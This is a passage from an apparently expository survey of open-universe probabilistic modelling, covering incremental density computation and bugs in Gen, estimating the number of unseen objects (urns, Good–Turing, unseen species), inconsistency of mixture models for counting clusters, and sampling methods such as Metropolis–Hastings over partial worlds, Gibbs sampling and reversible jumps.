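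The paper's small example puts these pieces together. A program draws n from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, creates n + 1 named options, gives each a value from a standard normal distribution, and picks one option at random. Consider the trace in which n is 1, the names are 0.27 and 0.81, their values are 0 and 1, and the program picks 0.81. Its density is

0.149 × 2! × 0.399 × 0.242 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0144.

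The factors come from the number n, the two fresh names, the two values and the final pick. If the trace recorded a pick of 0.50, which is not one of the options, the density would be zero.

### Scoring many slightly different traces

Finding plausible traces can take thousands or millions of density calculations. Metropolis–Hastings sampling, for instance, repeatedly proposes a small change to the current trace and uses the change in density to decide whether to accept it. If the proposal moves one data point to another cluster, only the factors for that point change. A system that recalculates the whole density still goes through all n points, so each proposal takes time proportional to n, or O(n). Reconsidering every point once then takes O(n²) time.

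Gen is a probabilistic programming system embedded in the language Julia. Its documentation page *Speeding Up Inference with the Static Modeling Language* explains that every update to a model written in Gen's general-purpose modelling language re-runs the entire model. The modeller can avoid this by rewriting the program in a more restricted language, with special loop constructs that mark which repetitions are independent of one another.

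Zaiser and colleagues automate the savings in two stages. The first translates the probabilistic program into an ordinary function that computes the density of a trace. This function follows the program's steps, but where the program would draw a value, it looks up the recorded one and multiplies a running product by that value's probability or density. The second stage turns this function into an incremental version, which returns the density and an "updater" that stores intermediate results. Given a description of a change to the trace, the updater computes the new density and returns a new updater for the next change.

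Most of the gain comes from how the updater handles loops. It stores the result of each repetition and can track which dictionary entries each one looked up. When one data point changes cluster, the updater recalculates only one repetition, so the computation per update falls from O(n) to O(1). When a cluster's centre moves, it recalculates only the repetitions for the points in that cluster.

The paper tests a Julia prototype on 16 kinds of update in six statistical models. It compares the prototype with full recalculation and with Gen's own incremental updates. The table gives the median time in milliseconds for some of these updates.

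| Update | Data points | Zaiser and colleagues | Full recalculation | Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create or remove an empty cluster | 200 | 0.238 | 2.35 | 3.61 |
| Split one point off as its own cluster, or merge it back | 200 | 0.219 | 2.32 | 4.10 |
| Move a point to an existing cluster | 200 | 0.225 | 8.76 | 0.032 |
| Reassign a point when the number of possible clusters is infinite | 200 | 0.183 | 6.64 | 5.14 |
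| Change the cluster parameters in a two-cluster model | 500 | 3.91 | 1.85 | 0.78 |

The prototype was faster than Gen on six of the 16 updates and slower on ten. Its largest speedups, 15 to 28 times, were on the three updates that can create or remove clusters. Gen was about seven times faster when a point moved between existing clusters. In the last row, changing the parameters of both clusters affects every point, so nothing can be reused, and the extra bookkeeping made the prototype take about twice as long as full recalculation.

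These timings give a modeller little reason to switch from Gen when the number of objects is fixed. For open-universe models, the reason to switch is stronger than the table shows, because the data sets were small. On some updates Gen's time grows with the number of points while the prototype's stays constant, so the gap should widen with more data. Of the three systems, only the prototype reached the intended growth rate on every update.

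The method handles loops over finite collections but not yet `while` loops or general recursion, so it cannot handle the program that writes random expressions. Böck and Cito (2026) allow `while` loops in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*. They prove that if a program contains K statements that draw random values, its density splits into K factors, even when loops or computed labels give it infinitely many random variables. Their analysis finds the factors, and the variables each one depends on, before the program runs. A sampler can then skip the factors that a change does not affect. On 16 test programs, most with `while` loops, the resulting speed-ups matched or exceeded those of existing techniques.

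Böck and Cito also show that programs with computed labels do not always correspond to Bayesian networks, partly because the dependencies may form a cycle. Milch's hurricane model is a natural example, since a program can sample which city is hit first and then generate the damage in that order. But Böck and Cito's formal language has no fresh names or unordered sets, so the modeller still has to choose labels that stay stable when objects are added or removed.

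### A wrong posterior without an error message

Reusing old results is risky because a program that fails to update every value affected by a change will keep computing with stale ones. Zaiser and colleagues found that Gen returned a wrong posterior for a correct two-cluster mixture model, and they traced the error to a bug in Gen's incremental updates. Gen gave no error signal, and its stated confidence did not drop.

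Gen had other problems in the tests. It sometimes crashed, silently computed incorrect densities, or fell back on full recalculation. The first mixture program assigned the points to clusters in one loop and generated their positions in another. Gen could reassign a point in constant time only after the two loops were merged. The clusters' means and covariances, however, needed separate loops, because Gen did not correctly track changes to pairs of values. These rewrites leave a program's distribution unchanged, so a modeller would have no reason to expect a different answer.

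In fairness to Gen, the benchmarks used an experimental feature that Gen leaves off by default because of known bugs. But its ordinary modelling language has had problems too. *Error in discard returned by update for DynamicDSLTrace with hierarchical addresses*, a bug report that a contributor opened in October 2023 according to Gen.jl's *Issues* list, concerns updates that reduce the number of objects. Gen is supposed to return a "discard", a record of the choices that the update deleted. In the report's two simple programs, the discard was correct when the choices had single-part labels, but the deleted choices were missing from it when they had two-part labels.

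The bug apparently came from a few lines of code that wrote the deleted choices into a temporary record and never read it again. A developer traced one of the lines to an earlier fix for the opposite bug, in which Gen had discarded choices it should have kept. The newer bug matters particularly for open-universe models because, when a sampler deletes an object, it needs the discarded values to calculate how likely the reverse move is, and so whether to accept the deletion.

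Zaiser and colleagues argue that such bugs are hard to avoid when one piece of code has to handle both probability and the reuse of old results. Their two stages separate these tasks. One proof shows that the first stage produces the correct density, and another shows that the incremental version always agrees with the original function. The proofs cover the paper's formal languages, while the Julia prototype implements the same design by somewhat different means. A user of any such system can also check the incremental density by occasionally recalculating it from scratch for the current trace. This would expose a wrong density but miss a faulty discard if the density was right.

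## Estimating how many objects have not been seen

A program can compute its posterior correctly and still estimate the number of objects poorly. Unobserved objects leave no data of their own, so any estimate of their number has to come from the observed objects and an assumption about how the two groups compare.

### A four-ball urn

The urn in the BLOG section had no upper limit on the number of balls, but a smaller urn is easy to work through by hand. It holds one, two, three or four balls, with probability 1/4 each, and every ball is blue with probability 1/2 and green otherwise. An observer who never misreads a colour draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees blue both times.

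With N balls, both draws are the same ball with probability 1/N, as before. A single ball is blue with probability 1/2, while two different balls are both blue with probability 1/4. The probability of the data is therefore

(1/N) × 1/2 + (1 − 1/N) × 1/4 = 1/4 + 1/(4N).

The prior is the same for every N, so dividing the four probabilities by their sum gives the posterior.

| Balls in the urn | Probability of two blue draws | Posterior | Chance that both draws were the same ball |
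|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Averaging the last column over the posterior gives a probability of 0.68 that both draws were the same ball. Before the draws it was 0.52, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The expected number of balls falls from 2.5 to 2.3. Both values change because matching colours make it more likely that the same ball was drawn twice, and such repeats are more common in urns with fewer balls.

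A system that decided whether both draws were the same ball before estimating the number of balls would overstate its evidence. They probably were the same ball, but treating that as certain would raise the probability that there is only one ball from 0.33 to 0.48. If one draw had been blue and the other green, they would certainly have been different balls. There could not then be only one ball, and four would be the most likely number, with probability 0.39.

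The probability of a single ball is 0.52 after ten blue draws, and it levels off at 8/15, or about 0.53, if the draws stay blue for ever. Endless blue draws would show that every ball in the urn is blue, which has probability 1/2ᴺ for an urn of N balls, but they could not distinguish four unmarked blue balls from one.

In *Object discovery and identification*, Kemp, Jern and Xu tested whether people reason about number and identity in this way. Twelve adults watched a computer display in which a robotic arm drew balls from an urn. Each ball had a serial number visible only under ultraviolet light, and the arm checked only some of the draws. In one condition, four white draws were all the same ball, and four grey draws went unchecked. White and grey came up equally often, which suggests one ball of each colour. In another condition, grey draws were three times as common as white ones. Participants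 then gave higher estimates of the total, so the grey draws affected their estimates even though nobody knew which balls they were. A BLOG-style model predicted this increase but did not get the peak of the estimates right.

### Priors on the number of objects

The Poisson prior from the BLOG urn makes even 16 balls unlikely. A modeller who has no idea whether there are 5 balls or 500 needs a wider prior. Kemp and colleagues made the probability of n balls proportional to 1/n, up to a limit of 1,000. This prior spreads its probability fairly evenly over orders of magnitude, with 0.39 on 1 to 10 balls, 0.30 on 11 to 100, and 0.31 on 101 to 1,000. The modeller has to choose a limit because the terms 1/n would otherwise add up to infinity.

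The estimate can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose someone draws ten balls, checks every serial number, and finds ten different balls. Under the Poisson prior, the posterior median is 13 balls, and the probability of more than 20 is below 0.001. Under the wide prior, the median is about 250, and raising that prior's limit from 1,000 to a million increases the median to about 9,000. Ten draws without a repeat rule out small numbers of balls, but they provide little evidence about whether the urn holds hundreds or many thousands.

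But if ten draws produce nine different balls, one of them twice, the median under the wide prior is about 60, whether the limit is 1,000 or a million.

The Dirichlet process instead assumes an infinite supply of possible objects and describes how quickly new ones appear. After m observations, the next one comes from a new object with probability α/(α + m), where the concentration α is a number the modeller sets. Otherwise it comes from an old object, chosen in proportion to how often each has appeared. With α = 1, the first observation is certain to come from a new object, the second does so with probability 1/2, and the third with probability 1/3. The expected number of distinct objects in 100 observations is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. It rises to about 9.8 in 10,000 observations and keeps growing slowly as more are made.

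This behaviour suits a vocabulary or a catalogue of species better than a fixed stock of objects. As Kemp and colleagues point out, the chance of a new object depends only on the number of draws so far. With α = 1, the fifth draw is new with probability 0.2, whether the first four showed one ball four times or four different balls. Under the 1/n prior (ignoring colour), the probability is 0.04 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. The participants' judgements also differed sharply between the two cases. Treating α as unknown would help, because four different balls are evidence for a large α. But a Dirichlet process still cannot estimate how many balls the urn holds, because it assumes there are infinitely many.

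### The chance that the next object is new

Some questions about unseen objects can be answered without a prior. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn is one never seen before. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) notes that their estimator assumes nothing about how common the different items are.

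Suppose a naturalist catches n butterflies, each an independent draw from a fixed population, and identifies the species of each. If one butterfly is set aside, its species is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when that species occurs once in the whole sample. The fraction of butterflies for which this is true is therefore the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by n. This fraction is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen species. With 200 singletons in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 0.2.

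The error is small on average. A species with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all species. The species is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected share of singletons is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, and the gap between them is at most 1/n, which is 0.001 in the example.

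Chance variation causes more error, though still a modest amount. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) notes that both the missing mass and the estimate stay close to their expected values. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the missing mass to bound how often language models make things up. It quotes an upper limit of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that, after n draws, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε. For 1,000 draws and an excess of 0.1, the limit is about 0.00005.

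These guarantees concern absolute error. If the missing mass is tiny, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator avoids this for every distribution. For example, a sample of 1,000 with no singletons gives an estimate of zero, but a species with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

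Good–Turing also assumes we know which observations come from the same object. If a citation index counts two spellings of one book as two books, it creates false singletons, which inflate the estimate. Radar blips carry no labels, so there are no singletons to count until some other method has matched the blips to aircraft. The estimate is therefore a useful check on an open-universe model where labels exist, but it cannot replace the model for unlabeled data.

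### From a probability to a number

Many objects can remain unseen even when the missing mass is small. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, and *Estimating the number of species to attain sufficient representation* (2016) counts 31,534 distinct ones, of which 14,376 occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 14,376/884,647, so about 1.6% of the words in a newly discovered text should be new. But according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted concluded in 1976 that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words. By that estimate, the unseen words make up more than half of his vocabulary but less than 2% of his word use.

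The sample gives only a lower bound on the number of unseen objects, because very different numbers can produce similar samples. The earlier sample of 1,000 draws with 200 singletons could arise if common objects account for 80% of the probability and two million equally rare objects share the remaining 20%. The sample should then contain about 200 rare objects, almost certainly each seen only once. It should look the same if two billion rare objects share the 20%. The missing mass is 0.2 in both cases, but the number of unseen objects differs by a factor of a thousand.

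Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, quote Good's remark that there may nearly always be "a very large number of extremely rare species". They prove that any method guaranteeing an upper limit on the number of classes with, say, 95% confidence must often return infinity.

If f₁ objects appear once and f₂ appear twice, a standard estimate of the minimum number unseen is f₁²/(2f₂). In one of Mao and Lindsay's examples, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 different genes, with 1,434 genes appearing once and 253 twice. The formula gives about 4,060 unseen genes, for a total of about 5,890. A sharper version of the bound raised the estimated total to 7,392.

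Between the next draw and the whole population lies the question of what a larger sample would contain. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, back from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer by a formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on up to fifteen times. Adding and subtracting the counts in turn,

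118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

For a new trip t times as long as the old one, the formula multiplies the i-th count by tⁱ. This works well up to t = 1, but at t = 2 the later terms become very large. With all fifteen of Corbet's counts, the formula predicts 8,388 new species, but without the last count it predicts minus 188,220.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by cutting it off at many different points and averaging the results. Their version works for new samples up to roughly log n times the size of the original, where n is the original sample size, and they prove that no method can go much further for every distribution. Estimating the total number of objects requires assuming a known minimum probability for the rarest one.

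The urn models make an even stronger assumption, that every ball is equally likely to be drawn. Under this assumption, drawing the same balls repeatedly provides a lot of information about how many there are. If some aircraft are much harder to detect than others, a model that treats them all alike may produce a narrow range for their number that comes from the assumption rather than the data.

### Counts that never settle

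Many applications involve counting groups, such as the types of cell in a tissue, usually with a mixture model like the clustering program in the last section. Each group has its own distribution, called a component, and the data points from one component form a cluster. An estimate of the number of components is consistent if it converges on the true number as the amount of data grows. Two popular kinds of model can give inconsistent estimates, even though consistency seems like a minimal requirement.

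*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) analyzes a simple case in which all the data come from one bell curve and the model uses bell curves of the correct width. Under a Dirichlet process with fixed concentration, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows, when it should go to 1.

The proof compares putting all n points in one cluster with moving a single point into a cluster of its own. With α = 1, each such split has only about 1/n of the prior probability of the single cluster, but there are n points to choose from. On average, a split worsens the fit by an amount that does not grow with n. Together, the single-point splits therefore keep a fixed share of the posterior, which is enough to hold the probability of one cluster below about 0.74 in the limit. Splitting off two points, three points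 and so on adds terms proportional to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without bound, so the probability of one cluster goes to zero. The model still estimates the overall distribution of the data well, because the extra clusters are tiny.

*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the negative result to a wider family of priors and discusses repairs, such as merging and discarding small clusters afterwards. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues report in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) that a proof in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows a prior on α can restore consistency. They add that it is unclear whether the proof covers the models most often used for clustering, which are multivariate bell curves of unknown shape. *CliPS* (2026), a guide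 to identifying clusters, accepts Dirichlet process mixtures provided α has a prior.

The more direct fix is to put a prior on the number of components. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that this gives a consistent estimate of that number under general conditions. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, showed that the samplers developed for Dirichlet processes work for these models with little change, which removed the main practical reason to prefer the Dirichlet process.

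Nobile's result requires the components to have exactly the shape that the model assumes. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow. Their theorem requires that the model can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired by adding components, and that the components satisfy some mild conditions, which bell curves with unknown means and variances do.

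With enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. But the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the model's components, so mixtures with at most, say, ten components can get only so close to it. As the posterior concentrates on distributions closer than that, the probability of ten or fewer components goes to zero, and the same happens for any other number. Setting a maximum does not help, because the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum.

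Cai and colleagues found the effect in samples of ordinary size. When they fitted bell curves to data that came from bell curves, the estimated number of components settled on the true number. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew from 50 points to 10,000. It also diverged when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution, centred away from the two real groups, although an estimate of three components would have been reasonable there.

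They also fitted the same model to larger and larger subsets of two gene-expression data sets, one from 3,008 mouse brain cells and one from 203 samples of human lung tissue. With 100 mouse cells, the posterior captured the known number of cell types. As more cells were added, it shifted to increasingly large numbers, and the lung data showed the same pattern. The posterior looked concentrated at any one sample size, so a scientist with a single data set would have had no reason to doubt it. Refitting the model to subsets of the data, as Cai and colleagues did, is a simple way to check whether the estimate keeps growing with sample size.

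### How much the wrong count matters

The theorem gives no rate, so we cannot use it to work out how wrong the count will be for a given sample. Chaumeny and colleagues studied almost the same mouse cells, which belong to seven known types, using the ten most variable genes. They fitted bell curves that allow the genes to be correlated within a type, and simpler ones that do not. With correlations, the most probable number of components was 8 under both the Dirichlet process and an explicit prior on the number. Without correlations, it was 18 under the Dirichlet process and 16 under the explicit prior. The shape of the components affected the count far more than the choice between the two priors.

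In simulations with four true clusters and 10,000 points, the Dirichlet process tended to give a few too many clusters. Analysts usually condense the sampler's output into one representative clustering. Two methods of doing this recovered exactly four clusters in all 50 simulated data sets, but another popular method produced 161 clusters in one example. None of the methods corrected for components of the wrong shape. When the model could not represent one tilted cluster, the best summaries usually gave seven clusters, with four of them covering the tilted one.

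Chaumeny and colleagues conclude that the results are often still interpretable, because the extra clusters mostly subdivide real ones. That seems a fair defence for a biologist who wants to sort cells and can merge similar groups by eye, but it does not help someone who wants to know how many types there are. The better model's answer of 8 also does not show that it had found the seven known types. Its clusters scored about 0.38 for agreement with those types, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. This is barely above the 0.34 scored by the model that found twice as many clusters.

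With a small sample, a model can find the right number of clusters or too many. In Miller and Harrison's analysis of 72 leukaemia patients, the posterior concentrated on three clusters, which matched the known subtypes with a few exceptions. But *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) reports that even with only 200 points, a model with bell-shaped errors tended to find too many components when the data were contaminated.

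The prior on where the components lie also affects the estimated count. Miller and Harrison warn that a vaguer prior pushes the posterior towards fewer components, even though it might seem more cautious. It spreads each extra component's prior probability over a wider range, most of which fits the data badly. They recommend varying this prior to see how much the estimate changes.

Newer methods are designed to tolerate a wrong shape. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to selecting models by predictive accuracy, since an extra component nearly always improves the fit of an imperfect model. Its criterion compares each component with the data assigned to it and ignores any mismatch below a tolerance ρ. It then picks the smallest number of components that minimises the remaining mismatch.

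On 80 sets of mouse cells, the criterion's estimate of the number of cell types was off by 2.4 on average, compared with about 7 for Seurat, a widely used program for this task. The criterion got the exact number wrong in 85% of the sets. On six sets of blood-cell measurements, an old rule of thumb called the elbow method did slightly better than the criterion.

The user also has to choose ρ, which sets how badly a component may fit before it counts as two. If similar data with known answers exist, the user can calibrate ρ on them. Otherwise, Li and colleagues offer only a heuristic, and they suspect that no fully general solution exists.

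## Sampling over worlds of different sizes

The posterior for the four-ball urn took four multiplications. No such calculation exists for the BLOG aircraft model, in which one complete world can contain infinitely many values. Software for such models mostly uses sampling. It generates worlds at random and estimates the probability of a query from how often the query is true in them.

Most samplers need a fixed list of variables. BUGS, a widely used statistics package, and Markov logic systems build the whole network before they start, and *Unifying Logic and Probability* points out that this requires a bound on the size of the world. If the bound is ten aircraft, for example, the model cannot represent an eleventh.

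Without a fixed list of variables, changing one variable can change which others exist. If the sampler turns a plane into a helicopter, the helicopter needs a rotor length that the old world did not contain. Densities also stop being comparable. Suppose the only unknowns are the positions of aircraft along a line. The density of a world with two aircraft is a probability per square kilometre, and with three aircraft it is a probability per cubic kilometre. The ratio of these densities changes by a factor of 1,000 when the modeller switches from kilometres to metres, so it can't be used to decide which world is more probable.

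### Likelihood weighting

Likelihood weighting, which van de Meent and colleagues consider arguably the simplest method of this kind, generates worlds from the prior without sampling the evidence, and weights each world by the probability of the observed values in that world. The estimated probability of a query is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all the worlds.

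In the BLOG urn example, we want to know whether two draws that both read blue were of the same ball. The sampler works backwards from the first reading, which depends on which ball was drawn, which in turn depends on the number of balls. It might sample seven balls, pick ball 3 and colour it blue, then pick ball 5 for the second reading and colour it green. The first reading is then correct and the second mistaken, so this world has weight 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and counts against "same ball".

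The algorithm of Milch and colleagues never samples colours for the other five balls, because neither the evidence nor the query depends on those colours. Leaving out such variables lets the algorithm finish each sample in finite time even when a contingent network has infinitely many variables.

The method does badly when the prior rarely generates worlds that fit the data. Arora and colleagues tested samplers on an urn in which each ball has a mass between 0 and 100 instead of a colour. The evidence is ten measured masses, with a typical error of 1, and they fall into at least four separate groups, near 18, 41, 62 and 82. Even if a sample assigns the draws to four balls correctly, the four random masses all land within two units of the right values only 0.04⁴ of the time, or about 2.6 times in a million. The whole estimate therefore depends on the few samples that happen to fit the data.

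A particle filter works better when observations arrive one after another. It runs many copies of the program, weights them after each observation, and replaces poorly fitting copies with duplicates of better ones. Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *Parallelizable Feynman–Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, proved that this works for programs with unbounded loops. They bound the error from cutting every run off after a fixed number of steps, and show that, up to that cut-off, the estimates converge to the right values as the number of copies grows. But a basic particle filter cannot change earlier states. If every surviving copy had two aircraft at step 5, the filter cannot add a third at that step when later evidence points to one.

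### Metropolis–Hastings over partial worlds

Metropolis–Hastings keeps one current world and goes on revising all of it. Write p for the probability of a world, evidence included, and q for the probability of proposing a particular move. The sampler accepts a proposed world with probability

min(1, [p(new) × q(new → old)] / [p(old) × q(old → new)]).

If the sampler rejects the proposal, it keeps the old world and counts it again. In the long run, the share of steps it spends in each world matches that world's posterior probability, provided the moves can eventually lead from any possible world to any other.

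Complete worlds are often too big to sample efficiently. A world in a citation model may contain 1,000 publications when the observed citations refer to only 200, and sampling titles for the other 800 would be wasted work. In *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, Milch and Russell (2012) therefore run the sampler over partial worlds and prove that the answers still converge under two conditions. Every complete world that fits the evidence must belong to exactly one partial world, since the sampler would otherwise miss some worlds or count them twice. Each partial world must also determine the answer to the query. Both conditions hold if the partial worlds are self-supporting and contain only what the evidence and the query need.

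BLOG's default sampler picks one unobserved variable X at random and draws a new value for it from its distribution given its parents. It then drops any variables that the new world does not need and adds any that it lacks, again drawing their values from the prior. Most of the acceptance formula cancels, because the probability of each newly drawn value appears once in p(new) and once in q(old → new). Arora and colleagues write what is left as

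min(1, (old variable count / new variable count) × product over Y of (new probability of Y / old probability of Y)),

where Y runs over the children of X that exist in both worlds. The counts leave out the evidence. They appear because the sampler chooses X with probability one over the count, so any given variable gets its turn less often in a larger world.

For example, suppose the urn holds three balls, the first draw was ball 1 and the second was ball 2. The sampler picks the number of balls as X and draws the value six. Before and after the move, the partial world has the same five unobserved variables: the number of balls, the two draws, and the colours of balls 1 and 2. The ratio of counts is 1. Each draw had probability 1/3 and now has probability 1/6, while the colours are as probable as before. The sampler accepts the move with probability

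(1/6)² / (1/3)² = 1/4.

For the way back, from six balls to three, the ratio is 4, so the sampler always accepts.

### Worlds that differ only in their numbering

The sampler can move back from six balls to three only while both draws refer to balls 1, 2 or 3. If the second draw was ball 5, that draw has probability zero in an urn of three balls, and the sampler has to reject the move. But the number 5 is as arbitrary as the aircraft slot numbers were. Two different balls from an urn of six can have 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of numbers, and only 3 × 2 = 6 of those pairs allow the move, so the numbering blocks it four times out of five.

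This problem is much worse in larger worlds. If 200 of 1,000 numbered publications have citations, and those 200 are randomly distributed over the numbers, the chance that none of the last hundred has a citation is less than one in ten billion. A move from 1,000 publications to 900 would therefore practically never succeed.

Milch and Russell treat all the renumbered worlds as one. Their partial worlds use identifiers without numbers, so the sampler records only that there are six balls and that the draws picked two different ones. If n objects exist and the partial world mentions m of them, it represents n!/(n − m)! numbered versions. These are equally probable, so the partial world's probability is that of a single version multiplied by this factor. The result is 6 × (1/3)² = 2/3 for three balls and 30 × (1/6)² = 5/6 for six, which are the correct probabilities that two draws pick different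 balls.

The move from three balls to six now has a ratio of (5/6)/(2/3) = 5/4, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move with probability 4/5, whichever balls were drawn. Overall, it switches between the two sizes four times as often as the numbered sampler.

The factor is correct only if something known identifies each object, as "the publication that citation 1 refers to" does. Otherwise, different numberings can describe overlapping sets of worlds, and counting them correctly can be as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

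Identifiers also make it easier to write a custom proposal, which for citations might split one publication into two or merge two into one. With numbers, the programmer must choose which unused publication a split should use. Always taking the lowest unused number can make moves irreversible. If the sampler merges publication 7 into publication 3 while number 1 is unused, a later split would create publication 1 instead of restoring 7.

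Milch and Russell compared their general engine with a Java program hand-written for almost the same model and proposal, on four sets of 295 to 514 citations. The accuracy was similar, but the general engine was about five times slower. On one set of 349 citations, 10,000 samples took 70 seconds instead of 14. The slowdown seems acceptable if it means not having to rewrite the program whenever the model changes, though the user still had to supply the proposal.

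### Shrinking and regrowing a world

A proposal drawn from the prior doesn't depend on the data. In the urn of masses, only about 4% of proposed masses fall within two units of a given measurement, and the sampler rejects nearly all the others. Gibbs sampling never rejects a proposed value. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of X by the probabilities of X's children given that value, then picks a value with probability proportional to these products.

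However, the products are undefined if some values of X require variables that the current world lacks. Suppose the aircraft in the current world is a plane that flashed. To compute the product for "helicopter", the sampler needs a rotor length. An earlier fix, designed for mixture models, draws the missing variables in advance, in the current world. But a plane's rotor length is null, and a helicopter's can't be, so the sampler would never switch to "helicopter". In other models, the sampler would have to draw infinitely many variables in advance.

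Arora and colleagues' sampler shrinks the world before extending it. It first reduces the world to its core, the variables that the evidence or the query needs whatever the value of X. In the example, the core is just the observed flash. The sampler then regrows a world for each other value of X, drawing the missing variables under that value, so a helicopter gets a helicopter's rotor length. Each world, including the current one, receives the weight

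(prior probability of X's value / number of unobserved variables) × (product of the probabilities of X's children in the core),

and the sampler picks one in proportion to its weight.

In the example from the section on BLOG, the world "a plane that flashed" has probability 0.05. It has one unobserved variable, so its weight is also 0.05. Suppose the other half of the aircraft are helicopters, and a helicopter with a short rotor flashes with probability 0.9. If the regrown helicopter has a short rotor, its world has two unobserved variables and a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.225. The sampler then switches to the helicopter with probability 0.225/0.275, or about 0.82.

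Arora and colleagues built this Gibbs sampler into a new BLOG compiler and compared it with the older Metropolis–Hastings sampler, in its original form and compiled. On a standard medical network with 37 variables, nine of them observed, the Gibbs sampler's estimates varied much less after two seconds than the compiled older sampler's did after 15 seconds or the original's did after 40. On the urn of masses, the Gibbs sampler and the compiled older sampler were about equally fast, because the Gibbs sampler did not yet handle continuous variables.

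The third test was a radar model with six blips, one of which showed a flash. The new sampler took less than a second to converge on the probability that a helicopter had caused the flash. The original sampler and a version of Gibbs without the shrinking step were not close after 30 seconds. This is the only test that gives much evidence about Gibbs sampling in an open universe, since the medical network has a fixed list of variables and the gain on the urn model came from compilation. However, it used a single small model that contains exactly the obstacle the method removes.

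### Births, deaths and reversible jumps

The new compiler changes the number of aircraft by proposing births, which add an aircraft without any blips, and deaths, which remove such an aircraft, rather than by resampling the number directly. If each aircraft should produce about a million blips, one with no blips is extremely improbable, so the sampler rejects the birth before other moves can attach any. Arora and colleagues therefore disregard this improbability when evaluating births during a start-up phase.

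If the new object has continuous properties, the sampler also has to deal with the mismatch between densities. Peter Green's reversible-jump method, published in 1995, is the standard solution. To go from a world x to a larger world x′, the sampler draws extra random numbers u with density g(u). A one-to-one function then turns (x, u) into (x′, u′), where u′ stands for any random numbers that the return move would need, with density g′(u′). Both pairs must contain the same number of continuous values. The sampler accepts with probability

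min(1, [p(x′) × r(x′ → x) × g′(u′)] / [p(x) × r(x → x′) × g(u)] × |J|).

Here r is the probability of choosing that particular move, and J is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches volumes.

A birth and its matching death illustrate the method. Suppose the current world has two aircraft on a 100-kilometre line, and one blip has no aircraft near it.

- The prior gives two and three aircraft equal probability and spreads each position evenly, with density 1/100 per kilometre.
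- The birth move leaves the existing aircraft alone and adds a third at position u, so J is 1 and the death needs no random numbers u′. It draws u from the 10 kilometres around the unexplained blip, with density 1/10 per kilometre.
- A third aircraft at the chosen position makes the data 20 times as probable.
- The sampler tries births and deaths equally often, and a death removes each of the three aircraft with probability 1/3. The aircraft form an unordered set, so the density also gains a factor of 3!/2! = 3, which cancels the 1/3.

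The ratio for the birth is

20 × (1/100) / (1/10) = 2,

so the sampler accepts it. The death has ratio 1/2, and the sampler accepts it half the time. Both densities are per kilometre, so switching to metres leaves the ratio at 2.

The Jacobian factor J matters when a move transforms existing values. For example, a move might use a random offset u to split an aircraft at x into two, at x − u and x + u. The map from (x, u) to (x − u, x + u) doubles areas, so J is 2.

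Gravitational-wave astronomers use such moves on a far larger scale. LISA, a planned space-based detector, will receive overlapping signals from millions of pairs of white dwarf stars in the Milky Way. Perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 of these binaries will be individually distinguishable, and each has eight parameters. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026) puts the whole problem at about 100,000 dimensions, with the number of sources unknown.

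Two of the analysis programs, GLASS and Erebor, use reversible jumps. A third, Gee-Moo, embeds every allowed number of sources in one larger space, much like the ten aircraft slots. On a current set of test data, Gee-Moo allows at most five binaries per frequency segment, while Erebor allows 15 to 20.

Valbusa Dall'Armi, Astorino and colleagues (2026), in *Global Fit Inference for LISA with samsara++*, use a method that never rejects a birth or death. At each step, their program calculates a rate for one possible birth and for the death of every current source, based on how each event would change the posterior. It then picks an event with probability proportional to its rate, and it can also adjust existing sources. A source that explains nothing in the data has a high death rate and soon disappears. The program also runs several samplers at once on flattened versions of the posterior, which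 helps it find strong signals without a long early phase in which the model has too many sources.

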